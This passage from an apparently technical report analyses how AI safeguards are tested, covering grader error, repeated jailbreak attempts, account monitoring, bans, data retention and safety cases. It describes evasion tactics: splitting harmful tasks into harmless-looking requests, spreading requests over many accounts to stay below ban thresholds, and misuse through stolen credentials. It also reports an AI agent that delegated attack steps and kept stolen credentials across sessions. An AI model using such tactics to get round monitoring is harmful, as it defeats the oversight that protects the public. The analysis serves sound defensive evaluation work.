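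False alarms matter most when an attack makes many attempts and needs only one success. If a grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe answers, there is a 63 per cent chance that it will record at least one false "success" in 100 safe answers to the same request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes a comparison in which the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms.

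In a system test, the grader may also resemble the stack's output filter. If it does, it will tend to miss the same harmful answers as the filter, and those are the ones that reach the user. The stack would then score best on the kinds of harmful answer that both miss. Using a different kind of grader, or human graders, reduces this risk.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must stand for quantities that are worth comparing, and each test must measure its quantity accurately. Grader error threatens the second condition, in a way that a short formula makes clear:

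measured rate = *c* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Here *c* is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and *f* is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. In one of their examples, the true attack success rate is 50 per cent for each of two systems, and the grader correctly classifies 80 per cent of each system's answers. If *c* is 90 per cent and *f* is 30 per cent for one system, its measured attack success rate is 60 per cent. If *c* is 76 per cent and *f* is 16 per cent for the other, its measured rate is 46 per cent. The measured rates of two equally safe systems then differ by 14 percentage points, even though the tester used the same grader and its overall accuracy was the same for both.

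When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber real attack successes. Suppose attacks succeed 0.5 per cent of the time, and the grader catches 90 per cent of harmful answers but also flags 1 per cent of safe ones. The measured success rate is then about 1.4 per cent, and more than two-thirds of the recorded successes are false. People can correct this by reading every flagged answer, since there won't be many. Missed successes are harder to find because they are scattered among thousands of unflagged answers, and people can read only a sample of those.

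The other condition fails when two tests count success differently. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier paper that reported success rates of 89 per cent for its own jailbreak and 31 per cent for a rival. The paper's own jailbreak had 392 responses per request and succeeded if the best one was harmful, while the rival had only one response. If each response has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98 per cent. When Chouldechova's team sent plain requests to an old model 50 times each, without a jailbreak, they got at least one harmful answer for 83 per cent of the requests. The 58-point difference is therefore weak evidence about which jailbreak is better.

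The test requests can also be flawed. In another published test, 10 requests were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case, would be borderline in seven and would be plainly allowed in two. A model that answered all ten would have looked very unsafe.

Grader errors that distort success rates sometimes leave rankings largely unchanged. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), two graders gave different success rates for 79 models but ranked them similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This supports comparing a very weak model with a very strong one, but it doesn't settle the order of two stacks with similar success rates, which is usually the comparison a developer cares about.

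### Running the same test twice

Even a perfect grader would not make a test fully repeatable. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with identical settings, under which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, and the answers changed for 6.3 per cent of them. The two answers typically matched for about 450 characters before diverging. When two continuations are almost equally likely, tiny rounding differences determine which one the model picks, and these differences depend on which other prompts the computer is processing at the same time. An outside tester can't control that on a public service, so a few changed answers don't prove that the developer has changed the stack.

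Chance in the attack itself causes more variation than grader error does. When the researchers split one run's repeated verdicts into two sets, the sets had a correlation of 0.926, compared with 0.620 between separate runs of the attack. Once the grader's verdicts are reasonably stable, a tester with money for more measurements should therefore usually spend it on repeating the attack.

Sending the same requests to both stacks removes some of the noise. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that differences between requests accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded. A stack tested with requests that succeed more easily could therefore look much weaker for that reason alone. When both stacks receive the same requests, the tester can compare them by counting only the cases where one held and the other failed.

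The perturbation aggregator appears to have reduced the genetic search's success rate, from 74 per cent against the bare model to 65 per cent, although the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap slightly. 43 attempts succeeded only without the aggregator and 15 succeeded only with it. If the aggregator made no difference, a split this uneven would be very unlikely (p = 0.0003). The p-value is somewhat too low because the 300 attempts were three tries at each of 100 requests and so were not independent, but this comparison is still a better guide than the overlapping intervals.

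Testers can also estimate each request's difficulty directly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards institute NIST, recommends statistical models that estimate both this difficulty and how much of the variation comes from each source.

### No breaks in 300 attempts

A strong stack may survive a whole test without a break. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no breaks in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent and 300 attempts, that is 4.9 per cent. Any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so a tester who sees no breaks can put the 95 per cent upper bound at about 1 per cent. A handy approximation is 3/*n*:

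| Independent attempts, no breaks | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Some common statistical software estimates uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results. If there were no successes, the bootstrap wrongly gives an interval from zero to zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore adds the exact upper bound on the success rate where this happened in its own tests.

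The bound also assumes that the grader catches every success. If it catches 69 per cent, as the graders did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's human-labelled sample, the upper bound after 300 attempts rises from 1.0 to about 1.4 per cent. If the grader never returns the verdict "harmful", a clean result gives no information about the success rate, however many attempts were made.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Testers often write many versions of a few basic requests, and a stack that stops one version will probably stop the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard approximation:

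effective number of attempts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of versions of each basic request and *r* is the correlation between their results. If 300 attempts consist of 30 requests in 10 versions each, and *r* is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 158 independent attempts. The upper bound is then roughly 1.9 per cent, nearly double the original figure.

Because requests differ in difficulty, even a random sample can miss a topic on which a stack always fails. Suppose that topic accounts for 0.5 per cent of the requests a tester might choose. A random sample of 300 requests has a 22 per cent chance of missing it. The 1 per cent bound would be correct as an average over all requests, but an attacker interested in that topic would succeed every time.

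The assumption that attempts are independent fails altogether when attackers learn from earlier ones. If a red-teamer makes 100 attempts and bases each one on the last, Kaur counts them as one trial, because they are all part of a single search. Someone else might start from a different idea and succeed. A red team that reports no breaks in 300 attempts from one long campaign therefore can't claim a 1 per cent upper bound.

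The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how often the same team breaks weak and strong stacks. Suppose a team breaks 90 per cent of weak stacks and 10 per cent of strong ones. Its failure is then nine times as likely against a strong stack as against a weak one, which is useful evidence. If it instead breaks 85 per cent of strong stacks, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely, which is weak evidence. Kaur suggests testing the team against a reference known to be vulnerable, though laboratories almost never report this. The success rate against strong stacks is harder to estimate because someone must first establish that a stack is strong.

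Comparing two low failure rates takes a much larger test than putting an upper bound on one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 independent requests for each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent. If a single system never fails during the test, about 300 requests are enough to put an upper bound of 1 per cent on its failure rate. A developer may therefore have good evidence that a new stack is strong but almost none that it is stronger than the old one.

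### From one attempt to fifty

Attackers rarely stop after one failure. If every attempt independently had the 1.4 per cent chance that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be:

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 51 per cent

The single-attempt figure, however, is an average over many requests and attacks. The invented cases in this table all have an average chance of 1.4 per cent per attempt and differ only in how that chance is spread over the requests.

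| How the requests differ | Requests broken after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have a 1.4% chance per attempt | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |
| A tenth have a 14% chance, the rest none | 1.4% | 8% | 10% |
| 1.4% always break, the rest never do | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

When requests differ in difficulty, using the average in the formula overstates how many will eventually break. But the formula can understate the risk from an attacker who learns from each refusal, whose chance of success in 50 tries may exceed 51 per cent. It also leaves out the possibility that the developer bans the account after the tenth try. The single-attempt figure alone doesn't show which of these effects is strongest.

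Testers can avoid the problem by making all 50 attempts on every request and reporting how many requests broke. This becomes expensive at 1,000 attempts, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict the result from 100. The obvious method, estimating each request's chance of breaking from its first 100 attempts and then applying the formula, tends to predict too few breaks because it treats any request that did not break in those attempts as unbreakable.

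Feng and colleagues instead assume that the requests' chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, and fit it to the first 100 attempts. The share of requests still unbroken then shrinks in a simple way:

share unbroken after *N* attempts ≈ share unbroken after *n* attempts × (*n*/*N*)^α

The fitted number α describes how quickly the share of unbroken requests falls with repeated attempts. If 40 per cent of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20 per cent will be unbroken after 1,000. Across three attacks, two models and two graders, the predictions for 1,000 attempts were wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the obvious method. The researchers also found that one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A ranking based on single attempts can therefore be wrong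 for an attacker who keeps trying.

The method still assumes independent attempts, and the fitted curve applies only to the attack, model, grader and set of requests that produced it. *Depth, Not Breadth* applied a version of the method to its own results and found that no single beta curve fitted them, because attempts almost always succeeded on some requests and hardly ever on many others. Before using such a prediction, a tester should check it by making the full 1,000 attempts on a smaller number of requests.

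*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, which is that a test may contain a thousand requests while a deployed model receives far more. A request that failed to get a harmful answer once still has some chance of getting one if someone sends it again. The researchers estimated that chance for every request in a small test, looked at how it rose among the ten most dangerous requests, and extended the trend to a larger number of requests.

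One study used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the most dangerous request in a set of 90,000, and 86 per cent of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to decide whether a problem deserves attention, but too rough to compare two similar stacks of safeguards, since a forecast of 1 per cent could correspond to a true value anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The method also assumes that the larger set contains the same kinds of requests and that attackers don't adapt. Most of the experiments relied on the probabilities the model assigned to its next words, which outside testers often can't see.

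### Judging a claimed difference

Suppose a developer announces that a new stack has halved the attack success rate from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, based on 12 breaks in 1,000 attempts on the old stack and 6 in 1,000 on the new one. If the stacks were equally strong and all attempts were independent, the 18 breaks would split at least this unevenly in about 24 per cent of tests. The new stack may well be better, but this test is only weak evidence of that. A reader could not do this calculation from the two percentages alone.

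To judge such a claim, a reader needs these figures for both stacks:

| Figure | What it lets the reader check |
|---|---|
| Numbers of requests, attempts per request and breaks | Whether chance could explain the difference |
| Share of requests broken after 1, 10 and 100 attempts | Whether the ranking changes when attackers persist |
| Number of requests that broke only the old stack, and only the new one | Whether the difference holds on identical requests |
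| Number of versions of each basic request, and how closely their results agree | How many independent attempts the test was worth |
| Grader's misses and false alarms on each stack's answers, judged by people | Whether the grader favoured one stack |
| Answers the grader refused to judge, and how the testers counted them | Whether refusals lowered the success rate |
| Results of a second run on each unchanged stack | How much the rates move by themselves |

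For red-teaming, the first row should give the number of campaigns, with the attempts in each listed separately. Two stacks with no breaks also need upper bounds on their break rates, because zero breaks in 50 attempts is a very different result from zero in 5,000.

Several of these figures already appear in published checklists. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to report the number of runs, the uncertainty and whether anyone compared an automated grader with people or with other graders. Their list is for tests of models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, but these items apply equally well to safeguards. Developers have most of this information when they finish a test, so publishing it would take little extra work. Yet in the nine public documents from leading developers that Kaur reviewed, only one harmful-answer rate came with the exact numbers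 of failures and trials.

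## Safeguards that act on accounts and over time

The tests described so far send requests to a system and grade the responses. Identity checks, account monitoring and bans have little effect on the results, because they control who can send requests and what happens to someone who has already sent a suspicious number of them, rather than judging single requests. Two systems can get the same score on 1,000 separate prompts even if one has excellent monitoring and the other has none.

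These safeguards therefore need measures of their own. The times in the table are rough guides.

| Safeguard | What goes in | What it decides | How long it takes | What testers could measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Documents, payment details, employer | Who gets an account | Minutes to days, before the first request | False identities accepted, honest applicants turned away |
| Tiered access | Credentials and intended use | Which version of the model someone may use | Days, before sensitive work starts | Unsuitable applicants approved, misuse by approved users |
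| Account monitoring | Requests, answers and login patterns | Which accounts need attention | Minutes to weeks after misuse starts | Share of misuse detected, time to detection |
| Human review | Flagged activity | Whether it is misuse | Hours to days | Reviewers' errors, time in the queue |
| Ban | The reviewer's verdict | Who loses access | Seconds, once someone decides | Harm before the ban, ease of returning under a new account, false suspensions |
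| Repair | A report of a working jailbreak | What to change in the stack | Days to weeks | Time to repair, variants that still work, new false refusals |

Identity checks and tiered access can wrongly accept or wrongly reject, as a filter can, so a tester could submit applications, some under false identities, and count the mistakes. The developer would have to agree to this, and the sample would be small. If a check rejected all of 30 false applications, the true rate at which it accepts them could still be as high as 10 per cent.

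Even a perfect check at sign-up can't stop someone who later steals an approved account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions misuse through stolen company credentials, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. The Frontier Model Forum suggests watching for logins from unexpected places and unusual patterns of use, especially on accounts with relaxed safeguards. Anthropic also combines relaxed safeguards with monitoring in its special access programme for cybersecurity work. Participants generally have to let the company retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Testing such an account with prompts would show only that its filters are looser, and would miss the monitoring meant to compensate.

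### Three flags and a ban

In this invented example, a filter misses 5 per cent of harmful requests, and each miss gives the attacker a harmful answer. An attacker who sends 100 harmful requests can expect five harmful answers. The developer then adds a rule that a reviewer checks any account the filter has flagged three times, immediately recognises the misuse and bans the account. On average, the third flag comes after about 3.2 requests (3/0.95). The attacker can now expect about 0.16 harmful answers, 97 per cent fewer than before, although the filter hasn't changed.

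The attacker can also spread the 100 requests over several accounts:

| Accounts | Requests planned per account | Requests sent before bans | Harmful answers expected | Accounts banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 25 | 4 | 79 | 3.9 | 25 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 5.0 | 0 |

With 50 accounts, none reaches three flags, so the rule has no effect. The filter's block rate is 95 per cent in every row, so a test of single prompts would give the same result for each row.

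The cost of opening accounts now matters a great deal. At $2 each, 50 accounts cost $100. If each account needs a separate verified identity that costs $200, the 50 accounts cost $10,000. The identity check doesn't itself stop harmful requests, but it affects which row of the table an attacker can afford. Monitoring that links the 50 accounts to one customer, for example through shared payment details, would bring the result back towards the first row.

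The example also assumes that the reviewer acts immediately. If the review takes a day and the attacker sends all 100 requests from one account in that time, about five get through, the same number as without the rule.

A less obvious assumption is that every request has the same 5 per cent chance of getting past the filter. If the filter instead misses everything on one topic, someone who asks only about that topic is never flagged, and the account is never reviewed. The filter and the review then fail together, because the review depends entirely on the filter's flags.

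Honest customers also accumulate flags. Suppose a customer sends 200 harmless requests a month, flags stay on record for a month, and three flags trigger a review. If the filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless requests and its errors are independent, the customer has a 32 per cent chance of being reviewed. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent, but that still means roughly 1,100 needless reviews for every million such customers. Real false flags would probably fall mostly on people such as virologists, whose ordinary work resembles misuse. A filter threshold that seems acceptable for blocking single messages may therefore be far too strict for suspending accounts.

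### Misuse divided into harmless-looking requests

The three-flag rule works only if some requests look harmful. Someone who applies for jobs under a false identity may ask for a cover letter one day and help with interview questions the next, and neither request is suspicious. A single-prompt test would count answering either one as correct and refusing as a mistake.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much such divided misuse achieves and how well a developer can detect it. They built a set of 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse and that a small open-weight model can't answer. The small model then tried to answer them with help from a stronger model, which received only harmless-looking parts of each task. These are the shares of questions answered correctly, in per cent:

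| Stronger model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Divided requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 19 | 51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 47 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 89 | 82 |

Divided requests had the largest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, the model that refused most when asked directly. A developer who improves refusals and tests them only with jailbreaks could miss the main remaining weakness. The published example questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent, which makes GPT-5's 51 per cent less impressive than the comparison with 1 per cent suggests. Brown and colleagues also treated the answers that strong models agreed on as correct, without having experts check them.

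The benefit was smaller for someone who already had a good open-weight model. With GPT-5's help, Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from 68 to 78 per cent, while Qwen3-235B's stayed at 73 per cent.

Brown and colleagues tested detection by asking a guard model to distinguish parts of the dangerous questions from parts of questions that models readily answer. Its AUROC was 0.60 for divided requests and 0.71 for jailbreaks, where 0.5 is chance. Training the guard model on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. Divided requests remained harder to detect, even though the developer in this test had an unrealistic advantage.

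They then judged whole users by having the detector consider up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests together. This raised the trained guard model's AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised a larger language model's from 0.71 to 0.86. The next table shows how often alarms were right when the detector was set to catch 90 per cent of the misuse.

| Share of a harmful user's requests that are harmful | Flagged requests that were harmful | Flagged users who were harmful |
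|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

Part of the contrast arises because harmful requests become rarer from row to row, while the share of harmful users in the sample presumably stays the same. Still, judging users clearly kept some useful information that judging requests lost.

In every row, more than four-fifths of the flagged users were harmless. A developer couldn't reasonably ban people on such evidence, though it might be good enough to choose cases for a human reviewer. Brown and colleagues also list false positive rates, but these are one minus the precision, so they don't show what share of all harmless users the detector would flag. Without that figure, nobody can estimate how many users a real service would wrongly suspend.

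The researchers simulated the users and assumed that the developer could trace all of a person's requests to one identity. They argue that switching accounts takes money and effort and may look suspicious. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection remains when someone uses 50 accounts.

### What the developer is allowed to keep

Monitoring an account over weeks requires records that last for weeks, and many companies don't want an AI developer to keep records of their use. Under a zero data retention agreement, the developer checks each request and answer and then discards them. Anthropic still keeps the classifiers' results under these agreements, so it could in principle count an account's flags. But a reviewer would normally have no conversation to read, and misuse split across several requests might not produce any flags.

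Anthropic concluded that this wasn't enough for its strongest models. It required Claude Fable 5 customers to accept 30 days of data retention, under a policy it dates from 9 June 2026. Banks and other regulated companies objected, and in September Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the customer stores requests and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems look for patterns across requests and open a case when they find one. The case contains no prompts or answers, and nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations.

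The system was meant to address misuse like the operation described in Anthropic's September threat report, in which an attacker targeted about 50 organisations. According to Pogorelec, an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A check that keeps no record of earlier requests can't connect those steps.

Anthropic notes that the data options don't change the model's behaviour. A test of single prompts should therefore give the same result whether a customer has 30-day retention, the older zero-retention terms or the new system. However, the developer can detect more misuse later under some of these arrangements than under others. Customers can also opt separately into holding the data, managing the keys and having only automated review. In a test of monitoring, the retention terms are as much a part of the deployment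 configuration as the choice of filter.

The new arrangement also sends flags to the customer, whose own staff now investigate them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm has to staff the alert queue itself. Anthropic's announcement sets no deadline for responding, so one customer could take ten minutes and another with identical software could take ten days. Leaving the response to the customer makes sense if a thief is using the customer's credentials, because the customer wants to stop the thief, but it offers less protection if the people who receive the warning are responsible for the misuse.

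A tester would also want to know how much past activity the monitoring covers, and whether it can connect accounts at different companies when each company's records are stored separately. Anthropic justified retention by saying that sophisticated misuse can span sessions and accounts. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, so the same questions apply to OpenAI.

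### Measuring speed

A simple formula shows why the time to a ban matters:

harmful answers before the ban ≈ harmful requests per day × share answered × days until the ban

If an attacker sends 100 harmful requests a day and the filter misses 5 per cent of them, a two-day delay allows about ten harmful answers. Halving the delay would reduce harm as much as halving the filter's miss rate, and may be easier. The formula treats all answers as equally harmful, so it works poorly when a single answer is enough to do the damage.

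Average detection times can also mislead because they leave out misuse that nobody detects. Suppose testers run 100 misusing accounts against two monitoring systems. System A catches 40 on the first day and no others, so its average is one day. System B also catches 40 on the first day, then another 40 on the tenth, so its average is 5.5 days. System B is better, but it would rank lower by average detection time. Reporting the share of accounts caught within one, seven and 30 days avoids this problem.

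OpenAI's November 2026 account of its monitoring includes figures for how much model use is monitored. These do not show how much misuse is detected, because a system can monitor all traffic and still recognise very little of the misuse in it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and external release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools.

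日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI also set up a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This does not include detection time, so if detecting a problem takes three days, the total is still about three days. The figure applies to research workloads, not customers' accounts. A developer could publish a similar figure for bans, but readers would also need the detection time.

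Testers should measure repair time from when the developer first receives a report of the weakness. Anthropic restored access on 1 July after the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026, which gives a rough upper limit on the repair time in that case, though it may have finished the repair well before then. A fast repair can be a poor one, for example if it blocks only the exact wording in the report. Testers can check the quality of a repair by trying variants of the jailbreak and rerunning a set of harmless requests to look for new refusals.

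### Testers' accounts and developers' records

An outside team that tests bans on an ordinary account will get banned. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, warn that people who circumvent safeguards may lose access. Developers can exempt testers' accounts so that the team can finish its work, but the test then no longer covers monitoring and bans. When a team reports thousands of attacks from one account, readers need to know whether the developer had exempted it, because if not, the account's survival is evidence about the monitoring.

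One way around this is for a few people at the developer to approve the test accounts without telling the staff who review flags. The testers then use harmless stand-ins for dangerous material and record when each account starts to misbehave, when someone notices and when the ban takes effect. After a ban, they try to return, and they record the cost and time. The Frontier Model Forum lists exercises in which one team attacks while another defends and monitors, and these could follow this pattern. Such tests take weeks, and a few dozen accounts can't give precise rates. They also show only how the monitoring handles the kinds of misuse the testers thought to imitate.

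Records of real misuse would be more representative, but developers hold nearly all of them. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the findings to improve its detection. The analysis covered only bans with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Even a complete list of bans would not show what share of misuse was detected, because nobody knows how many accounts involved in misuse went unnoticed.

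A developer with two separate ways of finding misuse can estimate the total number of accounts involved, including those it hasn't found. Suppose automated monitoring finds 600 accounts, investigators find 300 without using its flags, and 200 appear on both lists. If the methods work independently, the total is about 600 × 300 / 200 = 900. The developer has found 700 of them, or 78 per cent. But if both methods tend to find the same clumsy attackers, their failures are correlated, so the true total is higher and the detection rate lower than these estimates.

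Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret such records from outside. Its case studies cover operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Strong safeguards on those models could explain this, but Fable 5 was also available for only part of the period, and Anthropic may not have caught the model's more capable misusers. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so they aren't a representative sample.

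An assessor would need the developer's logs, review times and list of failed detections to tell these explanations apart. Publishing these records could expose customers' data and show attackers what the monitoring misses. GovAI researchers argue in a September 2026 paper that embedded assessments allow deeper examination of risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. Account monitoring is a clear example, although assessors would still need the customer's consent to see conversations that only the customer holds.

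## From test results to the risk from real attackers

An assessor with a developer's complete logs could work out how often the safeguards fail and how quickly the developer bans people who exploit the failures. The expected harm also depends on how many people try to cause it, how long they keep trying and what they can do with the answers they get. Safeguard tests measure few of these things, so any estimate of the risk from real attackers rests partly on assumptions.

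### From a harmful answer to actual harm

A simple formula for the risk is:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × share that get the answers they need × share of those that then succeed × damage per success

| Step | What a test can show | What someone has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| People start an attempt | Nothing | How many, with what skills and money |
| They persist until they get past the safeguards | How long testers needed | How long real attackers would keep going |
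| The answers are correct and useful | How experts grade them | That the attacker can tell good answers from bad ones |
| They carry out the attack | How volunteers do on safer stand-in tasks | That the real tasks are about as hard |
| The attack does damage | Nothing | How much |

An attack success rate, or a price per jailbreak such as FAR.AI's, helps only with the second row.

Even the first row causes disagreement. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, plan for an attacker with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved scientists. They got around controls on users from blocked regions and disguised the purpose of their research, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. One case,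 described by Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, was a request for help with a grant application to study how the chikungunya virus could spread more easily and evade immunity. Even after an investigation, Anthropic was unsure what the scientists intended, so nobody could say whether these cases should be counted as attempts.

The attacker's skill affects the later rows too. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Others expect a lack of hands-on experience to stop most people at the fourth row. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue against relying on this barrier in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, because they think the simplest route to biological misuse needs only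 basic laboratory skills.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer, for much the same reason as multiplying filters' miss rates. Suppose 100 people make an attempt. Ten are skilled, of whom half get the answers they need, and a fifth of those succeed. Of the other 90, 5 per cent get the answers and none succeed, so there is one success in total. Across all 100 people, 9.5 per cent get the answers, and 2 per cent would succeed if they had them. Multiplying these averages gives an estimate of 0.19 successes, about a fifth of the true number, because skilled people are more likely both to get the answers and to succeed with them.

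### How testers differ from attackers

A red team stands in for the real attackers, but it differs from them in ways that push the estimate in both directions.

| | Hired tester | Real attacker | Likely effect on the risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Chosen for skill at jailbreaking | Anyone from a novice to a state's hackers | Too high for novices, perhaps too low for states |
| Motive | A wage or a bonus | Money, ideology, orders | Too low if testers lose interest |
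| Time | Days or weeks | Possibly months | Too low |
| Fear of detection | None | A ban or arrest | Too high |
| Access | Often details of the safeguards and feedback on answers | Whatever outsiders can find, buy or steal | Usually too high |

A developer can use pay to motivate the contractors who test its safeguards. In the scheme that Clymer and colleagues describe, contractors earn a bonus for getting harmful answers. They own no shares in the developer, because a shareholder might prefer the release to go ahead. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the rest. Fear of arrest is harder to reproduce, because it may stop some would-be attackers from ever starting, and the developer can't count those people in a test.

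Developers have several reasons to give testers more access than attackers have. Extra information partly makes up for a short test, and attackers may learn the same facts later if the developer publishes a description of its safeguards. It also seems safer to overestimate a risk than to underestimate it. But the result is then a bound on the risk instead of an estimate, and nobody knows how far that bound is from the actual risk.

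Even the rules for submitting answers can change the result. Clymer and colleagues compare three options. The most realistic withholds the correct answers from testers and penalises wrong submissions, since a real attacker who trusts a wrong answer loses time. A more generous option lets testers submit as often as every five minutes without a penalty. The most generous tells them the correct answer beforehand, so that they can see where the model is wrong. If testers needed six days per request under the first rule and two under the second, a developer that chose the first could report a delay three times as long for the same safeguards.

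Giving testers more access doesn't always make a test cautious enough, because real attackers have options that testers lack. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. With the stolen key, they didn't need to pass an identity check. Testers can't lawfully steal accounts, so Clymer and colleagues propose that experts estimate the effect of illegal methods.

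The risk also depends on the number of attackers. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a month, a team of 20 has a 2 per cent chance of finding one. Among 2,000 people working separately, the chance that at least one finds it is 86 per cent, and that person may share it with everyone else.

### The example safety case, step by step

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring structured ways to use safeguard tests to estimate residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Clymer and colleagues, who include staff of the AI Security Institute (AISI), made the most detailed public attempt, a safety case for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In the accompanying post, *Making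 safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI says it aimed to find safeguard metrics for which a developer could set release thresholds.

The developer first chooses a limit *T* on the expected harm its assistant may add. Experts then write a set of harmful requests covering one route to harm. The people who build the safeguards don't see these requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to them.

Next, a red team tries to get the requests answered. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The scores produce a curve for each tester that shows how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

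Bans need a separate test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. During the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. The penalty is based on how long a second team takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. The developer can also test separately how well it patches jailbreaks. When a tester finds one, the developer makes variations of it and distributes them among the red team to get more cases for testing its patches.

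This is one of the few worked-out methods for combining component tests with a test of the larger system. It works because both kinds of result are measured in the attacker's time, whereas a block rate and a ban rate have no common unit.

The developer then puts the result into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model:

added risk = risk with the safeguarded assistant − risk with no assistant

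Each of the two risks on the right is:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* will succeed, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. When there is no assistant, the paper's formula uses the success curve for an assistant without safeguards. This is apparently a misprint, since the paper defines a separate curve for the case with no assistant.

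Safeguards enter through one further equation:

*p*_safeguarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unsafeguarded(*r*/*Q*)

An attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. Evading safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days. An attacker who persists has the same chance of success as without safeguards, only later, and some attackers will have given up by then.

| Input | Where it comes from |
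|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement |
| How long attackers persist | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without AI | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with unsafeguarded AI | Expert judgement, using tests of the model's abilities |
| Requests per day | Expert judgement, using the same tests |
| Time to evade the safeguards | Red team's results, extended beyond the test |

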